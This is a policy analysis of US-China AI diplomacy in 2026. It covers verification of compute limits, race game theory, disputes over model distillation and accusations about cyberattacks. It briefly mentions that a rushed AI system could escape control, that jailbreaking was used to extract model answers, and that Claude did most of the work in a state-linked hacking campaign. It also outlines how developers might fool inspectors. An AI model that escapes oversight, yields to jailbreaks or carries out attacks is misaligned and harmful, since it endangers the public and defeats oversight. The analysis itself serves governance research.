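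On-site inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register and look for hidden rooms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical access can often replace technical tools that do not yet work. The method is ready, but access is politically difficult because inspectors might learn how a company connects its chips or which military customers it serves. Escorts and agreed routes would reduce this risk, as they do in nuclear inspections.

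Inspectors do not have to be certain of catching a cheater. Parshall uses a standard rule from arms control, under which a rational government cheats only if

probability of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

If the gain from a secret model were four times the loss from the penalty, inspectors would need more than an 80 per cent chance of catching it to deter cheating. Superpowers would struggle to penalise each other. Neither the United States nor China can fine the other, and China would hardly fear losing access to American chips that it already cannot buy.

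### Recording what chips do

An AI chip could keep a signed record of its work, including which program it ran and which model it produced. This would give inspectors the clearest view of any method. The chip would need secure boot, a feature that lets it start only with approved software that its owner cannot alter. Many chips have a version of this feature, but Baker and colleagues doubt that current ones would withstand an attack by a government. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

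Each side would also have to trust the other's chips. Beijing already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain back doors, and Washington would be very unlikely to trust data from Huawei's chips about what the company's customers were doing.

Separate recording devices on the cables between servers could avoid part of this problem. Engineers from both countries could inspect these simple devices much more easily than AI chips, and owners could add them to existing equipment. However, each device would record only the data that crossed its cable, and those data would be readable only if they were unencrypted or the key was available. The data could include parts of the model, so Baker and colleagues suggest analysing them on a secure computer that releases only a verdict.

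Engineers have started to build such systems. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two pilots. Amodo runs one on a rack of H200s. In the other, by the start-up Lucid Computing, a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring of H100 servers and publishes the failures too. Amodo has a commercial interest in verification. Success on a few racks would also not show that monitoring works in a data centre with 100,000 chips whose owner wants it to fail.

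### Re-running part of a training run

A developer could prove how it trained a model by letting inspectors repeat small parts of the work:

1. During training, the developer saves regular snapshots of the model and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each, which fixes its contents without revealing them.
2. After training, the inspectors choose some intervals between snapshots at random.
3. The developer provides the opening snapshot, data and code for each interval.
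4. The inspectors run the interval again and compare the result with the next snapshot.

If a developer had faked 5 per cent of the training intervals, checking 59 at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fake. *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds a signed record in which each update refers to the one before, so nobody can later replace an update without breaking the chain. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses measurements from the training run to choose which intervals to check more closely.

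Even an honest rerun of a computation rarely produces exactly the same numbers because, as *OVIG* (2026) points out, different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently. Inspectors must therefore accept small differences. A skilled cheater might hide a change within that tolerance, or design data that make a false history look genuine.

The larger limitation is that re-running can test only what a developer declares. Inspectors could confirm that an approved model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, but would learn nothing about a second model trained on 50,000 secret chips. Re-running also exposes more valuable secrets than any other method, because inspectors need the model, the data and the code. Baker and colleagues propose a small data centre that both sides would guard, though nobody has built one. The inspecting country would supply and operate the computers, while the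 developer's country would search everyone who left and control every outgoing message.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Secret projects need people, any of whom could report a violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who build and maintain data centres. Interviews might also expose inconsistent stories. An agreement could give employees regular private meetings with inspectors and rewards for accurate reports.

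These methods are ready now, but nobody can say how well they would work. A government could try to evade them by choosing a small, loyal team and watching it closely. AI is also taking over much of the research and programming, which reduces the number of people who would have to know about a violation. Talking to foreign inspectors would be riskier for employees in China than for those in the US, so the same programme might expose more American violations than Chinese ones.

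Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit sources and break into networks without anyone's consent. They may also learn far more than whether a country is keeping an agreement, and they often cannot publish their evidence without exposing how they got it. Still, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

### What nuclear inspection can teach

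Nuclear inspectors cannot measure material exactly. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kilograms a year, so a 1 per cent measurement error amounts to enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore supplements its material accounting with cameras, seals and frequent visits, and AI inspectors would need a similar mix of methods.

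Arms control also offers a precedent for sharing technical data. Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other almost all the measurements that their missiles transmitted during test flights. Scher and colleagues add that each side had to provide the equipment to play back the recordings.

The comparison with nuclear arms control fails in several ways. The number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability falls steadily as training methods improve, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. The same chips can serve customers during the day and train a forbidden model at night. After a secret training run, the developer can copy the model onto a few drives, so destroying the chips would not undo the violation. Inspectors also cannot prove that a country has deleted every copy of a model, whereas they can watch it cut up a missile.

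The politics also differ, because the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would apply to the two strongest powers in AI. China has never let foreign inspectors count its nuclear warheads, but it admits international inspectors to its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Feasible within a few years?

Harack and colleagues are the most confident. They believe governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years, using simple monitoring devices and a jointly checked data centre for the analysis. They reached this conclusion while assuming that developers can spread training over many sites and that methods improve quickly. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every form of cheating they identified, but expect that cheaters could get round the technical methods until researchers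 make substantial progress.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree that inspectors could control known data centres and new chips. But they expect hidden ones to become impossible to find as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. Even a perfect recorder or an exact re-run would not help with a site that inspectors never enter.

Much of this disagreement therefore depends on where governments set the limit. To reach 10²⁷ operations, a two-year secret run would need about 39,000 of the chips in the example, and hiding them would be a huge undertaking. To reach 10²⁵, it would need fewer than 400, which could fit in a few ordinary buildings. A high limit looks verifiable within years if both sides open their data centres, but a low one does not, and progress in training will push governments towards lower limits. Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could hold back a given ability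 for ever, and see verification as a way to gain time to build defences.

Some of the preparation has begun outside government. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On 24 November, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Chinese and Western researchers called for research on verification that both countries could trust (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The two governments included no such research in the results they published after their autumn summits, and the optimistic estimate of a "few years" counts only from the start of a serious effort.

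## Rivalry, mutual accusations and domestic politics

Better verification would help only if Washington and Beijing wanted an agreement to verify, and neither has publicly offered to slow its development of AI. When the two presidents agreed on the incident channel in September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews. Bessent's plans for the dialogue also include no commitment to slow down (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). In June he had said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

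### When restraint pays

A simple game shows why two governments might race even if both would prefer not to. Each government chooses either to race ahead or to show restraint, such as by holding back a powerful model until its developer can control it. The numbers are invented, and a higher number means a better result for that government.

| | China shows restraint | China races |
|---|---|---|
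| **United States shows restraint** | 4 each | United States 0, China 3 |
| **United States races** | United States 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Suppose American officials believe that China will show restraint with probability *p*. Restraint then brings the United States 4*p* on average, and racing brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good if

4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3.

The calculation is the same for China. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each government would hold back if it were confident enough that the other would too. But if each thinks the other is only 50% likely to hold back, both race, and each gets a payoff of 2 instead of the 4 it would get if both held back.

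If the reward for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing brings 2 + 3*p*, while restraint brings 4*p*, which is less for any probability *p*. Even a government certain of its rival's restraint would race, because 5 is more than 4. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, trust does not help, and restraint becomes worthwhile only if something changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for cheating.

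Whether the race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the winner would get. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because a rushed system could escape control or provoke a war, and the country that built it would suffer too. The Dutch defence minister applied the prisoner's dilemma to limits on military AI, and Harack, Trager and colleagues applied it to agreements that are hard to verify. Bessent's remark in June is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, since he ranked losing the lead as worse than any danger from the technology itself.

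Both views can be right about different commitments. A country gains little by hiding its AI incidents while others report theirs, but it could gain a great deal if it kept training larger models after everyone else had stopped.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The United States is ahead of China, although the game treats them as equals. Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one. Top ratings were around 1,500 points at the time, so the lead was about 40 points, and users would have preferred the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. Arena measures performance on everyday questions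 better than on the hardest tasks.

In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, said the same month that the leading Chinese models were "only a matter of months behind".

Developers in both countries have released much stronger models since then. In July the Beijing company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which matched the most advanced models OpenAI and Anthropic had released, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

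By November some Chinese developers were slowing down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or longer if it loses access to computing power abroad. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed its November target for a model with about three trillion parameters. It instead released one with 750 billion, which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size. A gap of several months is a reasonable estimate for late 2026, and it could widen in 2027 if the new rule on remote access works.

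The gap is so short that the United States could lose its lead if it paused for half a year while China carried on. A joint pause would keep China in second place, which gives China a different reason to refuse one. According to Fudan University, Bessent said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead". If he meant it, a Chinese breakthrough could make Washington less willing to talk, even though the risks would have grown.

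### The dispute over copied models

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Many companies do this with their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. American developers object when a rival collects their models' answers without permission, often through fake accounts.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Defense One (2026). The same month, OpenAI told members of Congress that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek.

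Kratsios made the same accusation in a memo to government departments on 23 April, writing that foreign entities, mainly in China, were conducting "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to Asia Times, they used tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). He did not name any companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which supports strong action, acknowledges that the public debate has relied on disclosures by the American companies, and that nobody has shown how much any particular Chinese developer depends on copying.

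In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). A White House official added that the company had used banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, *White House*, 2026). China replied that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers also objected that the government had shown no evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

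The dates are consistent with both accounts. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. Five weeks is too short to train a model that large from scratch, but long enough to improve a nearly finished one with another model's answers.

The best evidence that distillation matters came later, when a person familiar with the Chinese companies told Reuters that better American safeguards against distillation had helped to delay Z.AI's large model, The Business Times reported. The safeguards could hardly have delayed it unless Z.AI had been relying on answers from American models. But the source was anonymous, and the delay doesn't show whether Moonshot relied on them too.

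This dispute has already affected diplomacy. On 21 July, the day Reuters revealed plans for the AI dialogue, Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese developers that had stolen from American companies. Intellectual property had been planned as a main subject but was missing when the two governments announced the dialogue in September. The dispute also makes it harder to compare testing methods, because a company that believes Chinese rivals are harvesting its model's answers has little reason to let officials explain to Beijing how its safeguards work.

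### Chinese models and the French supermarkets

On the night of 12 October 2026, hackers took control of refrigeration equipment in French supermarkets and set the temperature to 50°C. The attack affected about 700 shops and the country's public blood service, according to the Chinese news site Guancha. France blamed Iran, summoned its ambassador and said it would seek European sanctions (Associated Press' *France Blames Iran for a Cyberattack That Heated Supermarket Refrigerators* (2026)). Iran's foreign minister denied the accusation.

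On 12 November, Bessent linked the attack to China as well. At the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, he called it "the worst of all worlds: the Iranians using a Chinese model", according to International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026). He also said Chinese models were dangerous because they lacked guardrails. He published no evidence that the hackers had used one.

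Chinese commentators focused on that gap. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, called for technical analysis instead of political accusations, as Yin reported in *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (2026). The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily called the claim a baseless smear. Two weeks before Bessent spoke, China's Ministry of State Security had said that the attack involved finding exposed devices, getting past their login and sending false commands, and that none of this took particularly sophisticated technology (Global Times' *French supermarket cyberattacks highlights physical risks of hacking* (2026)).

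Hackers could still have used AI to do those steps faster, so the ministry's account does not refute Bessent, but it does mean that the attack itself is not evidence that they used AI. Proof would probably have to come from the hackers' own computers or messages, because a Chinese developer has no record of how people use a model they have downloaded. Even if Bessent was right, he was describing Iran's use of a publicly available tool, not a Chinese attack.

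American models have the same problem. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and that the model had done most of the work. Anthropic could detect the attacks and close the hackers' accounts because they used its own service. A developer can't do this when people run an open model on their own hardware, which is the stronger part of Bessent's complaint.

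Bessent, who leads the dialogue, made the supermarket accusation two days after a speech about shared risks and a week before the Shenzhen summit, though no meeting is known to have failed because of it. Asking Beijing privately would have been a natural first use of the incident channel, but neither government has announced that the channel is working.

### China's charges against the United States

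Beijing's main accusation is that Washington is pursuing containment, using national security as an excuse to hold back China's development. American officials have supplied much of the evidence. According to Fudan University, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said after the May summit that it would be "dumb" to sell advanced technology to "a country that could reverse engineer it and leapfrog it". The stated purpose of the remote-access rule is also to make it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models.

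Washington answers that its controls cover only technology with military uses, and that it has offered China the H200 chip. This is a fair reply to the charge that it wants to hold back China's whole economy, but it is less convincing for AI, because hospitals, online shops and armies use the same chips. China's complaint also helped stall the 2024 Geneva talks.

China also accuses the United States of hacking. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, had broken into the centre in Xi'an that keeps China's official time. According to the ministry, the intruders first exploited a flaw in employees' foreign-made phones in 2022 and later used 42 hacking tools. Outsiders could not examine the affected computers. The American embassy did not address the accusation directly but called China the most persistent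 threat to American networks.

Each government has reason to distrust the other. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed in 2014 that the National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's servers. American agencies and their allies have published technical evidence that a Chinese group they call Volt Typhoon broke into American energy, water and transport networks. China denies the accusation. If one country sent an alert about a runaway AI program, the other's security officials would read it with this history in mind.

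### Different aims for the talks

Washington wants China's help with specific dangers. In May, Bessent said the two countries would work on a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Analysts took him to mean actors such as criminals or terrorists who might use a frontier model to attack the financial system. According to Fudan University, he also wanted to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and spread them around the world.

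China puts development first and wants wider access to technology for itself and for the poorer countries it courts. On open models, this conflicts with the American aim of keeping AI from dangerous non-state actors. Anyone can download Kimi K3, which makes it attractive to a start-up in Ethiopia and also to a criminal group. A strict American protocol against non-state actors would have to limit such releases, and China would lose one of the main things it offers WAICO's members.

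The two sides also disagree about which concession would show good faith. Fudan University described advanced chips as the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Washington keeps chip controls out of that dialogue, so the agenda covers alerts and testing methods but not the subject on which China most wants progress.

### Two readings of "strategic stability"

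During the Cold War, "strategic stability" meant that neither superpower could gain by striking first with nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi applied the phrase to the whole US-China relationship. Zongyuan Zoe Liu of the Council on Foreign Relations compared the two governments' accounts and found that they had agreed on the phrase but not on what it meant.

In Washington the phrase usually means reducing the risk of conflict while competition continues. The White House added that stability must rest on "fairness and reciprocity", which lets it withdraw if it feels cheated. Wang Yi's version included keeping competition within "proper limits" and respecting China's "core interests" and development path. He also tied it to the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, which deal largely with Taiwan.

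An American official can tighten chip controls and still believe relations are stable as long as the two sides keep talking, while a Chinese official sees the same step as going beyond the proper limits. This probably explains why MOFCOM said the November rule departed from what the leaders had agreed.

### Pressure in Washington

In the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese satellite-imagery firms, the Treasury sanctioned several Chinese oil refineries, and Kratsios issued his memo on copying. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* attributed these steps to China hawks in the administration who wanted to undercut the case for closer ties. The summit went ahead but produced no written text on AI.

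The truce has also restrained the hawks. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The Commerce Department had not published the additions by June 2026 because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing, according to the Reuters report summarised in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at Commerce, had tried to avoid listing Chinese companies since late 2025. Commerce had not added a company of any nationality since October 2025, the longest gap in more than ten years (Sputnik's *美国暂缓将DeepSeek及百余家公司列入贸易黑名单* (2026)).

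Commerce delayed new listings to protect the truce, while Treasury Secretary Bessent, who negotiates with China, complained that it had acted too slowly against Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. His department then helped write the remote-access rule. The split between the two departments is therefore not simply one between hawks and doves. Chinese negotiators face an official who offers cooperation on risks and also helps draft the restrictions they want removed. He can speak with authority about both, but they may doubt that his promises will last.

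Members of Congress mostly want tougher rules. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 22 April, the day before Kratsios's memo. The bill would give the government 180 days to identify companies that copy American models, put them on a public list and consider them for the Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their assets. Just Security argues that this discretion creates leverage because he could hold off if the copying stopped. The Chip Security Act, by contrast, would leave Bessent with less to offer.

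Companies lobby for different policies. Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter controls, and on the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing it published a report warning that remote access, loopholes and distillation could bring Chinese developers within a few months of American ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in tighter controls, since cheap Chinese models compete with its own. Cloud providers worry about the cost of checking customers under the model-theft bill. Many American businesses already use Chinese open models, which may be one reason officials distanced themselves from a report in July that the administration was considering a complete ban.

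### Self-reliance in China

Chinese politics is harder to observe, but the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–30 five-year plan made greater technological self-reliance a central goal. Chinese chips made up more than 41 per cent of AI accelerator shipments in China in 2025, according to Fudan University, and DeepSeek-V4 can run on Huawei chips.

Around the time of the May summit, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. The total could have reached 750,000, but Nvidia had delivered none by late May. Trump said that China had not approved the purchases because "they want to develop their own". Fudan University blamed the American conditions, especially the US government's share of the revenue and the requirement that the chips be tested in the United States, where some feared they could be tampered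 with.

Self-reliance suits Huawei better than Moonshot, which needs foreign computing power now. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026) reports that Beijing has also blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI company that began in China. A government that guards its AI companies this closely is unlikely to let American inspectors study their models.

### Taiwan and tariffs

In July 2024 China suspended consultations with the United States on arms control and nuclear non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The consultations had resumed only the previous November, after a gap of about five years. A dispute over Taiwan could end an AI dialogue in the same way.

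In Beijing in May, Xi called Taiwan the "most important issue" between China and the United States, but the White House left it out of its fact sheet. Trump afterwards described arms sales to Taiwan as a "very good negotiating chip". Other American officials insisted that policy had not changed, while Harding, who studies the region at the Heritage Foundation, warned that bargaining with arms sales would be a grave miscalculation. Taiwan makes almost all of the world's advanced AI processors, so a conflict there would damage both the American and Chinese AI industries.

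Tariffs shorten the timetable for the talks because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and the two sides have not finished their deal on tariff cuts. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who expect the unfinished tariff deal, the new chip rule and changing politics in Washington to test the relationship. Since Bessent and He Lifeng lead both sets of talks, a quarrel over tariffs could also delay the incident channel.

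### Can rivals still cooperate?

One reason for optimism is that the two governments will face each other repeatedly. In the version of the game where racing alone brings 5, suppose each side shows restraint until the other races, then races every year after that. If a government values next year's result at a fraction *d* of this year's, lasting restraint is worth 4/(1 − *d*). Cheating brings 5 once and 2 in every later year, for a total of 5 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *d* ≥ 1/3, so even a fairly impatient government would keep showing restraint.

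Under the trade truce, Washington held back more than 100 listings and Beijing suspended its rare-earth controls. Each gave up a measure it wanted largely because the other could retaliate. The same logic could support an AI agreement if each side could detect a breach and a year's head start were not decisive. The promise of future cooperation would mean little to American officials who believe that the first country to build a superintelligence wins for good.

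Rival states cooperate more easily when the danger comes from someone else. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 during the Vietnam War, because neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. Washington and Beijing have a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals. They would have to agree before such models became available for download, since nobody can recall copies afterwards.

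Regular talks can also change the payoffs. If engineers persuaded both governments that a rushed model could escape control, the payoff for racing alone would look smaller, perhaps 3 instead of 5, and trust would start to matter.

Sceptics think both sides mainly want time. Liu writes that Xi can accept some purchases of American goods if he gains "time, predictability, and recognition" in return. Axios reported that both governments are working hard to depend less on each other while their leaders act as friends. China needs years to build enough good chips of its own, and the United States needs years to open rare-earth mines and refineries. Harding called the May summit a "maintenance check" that left the rivalry unchanged.

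The events of autumn 2026 fit this view well. The two governments announced a dialogue and a channel but accepted no limit on their own AI, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi. Yet a government that is stalling can still want protection from accidents. If it promptly alerted the other government to an embarrassing failure of one of its own models, that would be good evidence that it did, because a government interested only in delay would have every reason to keep quiet.
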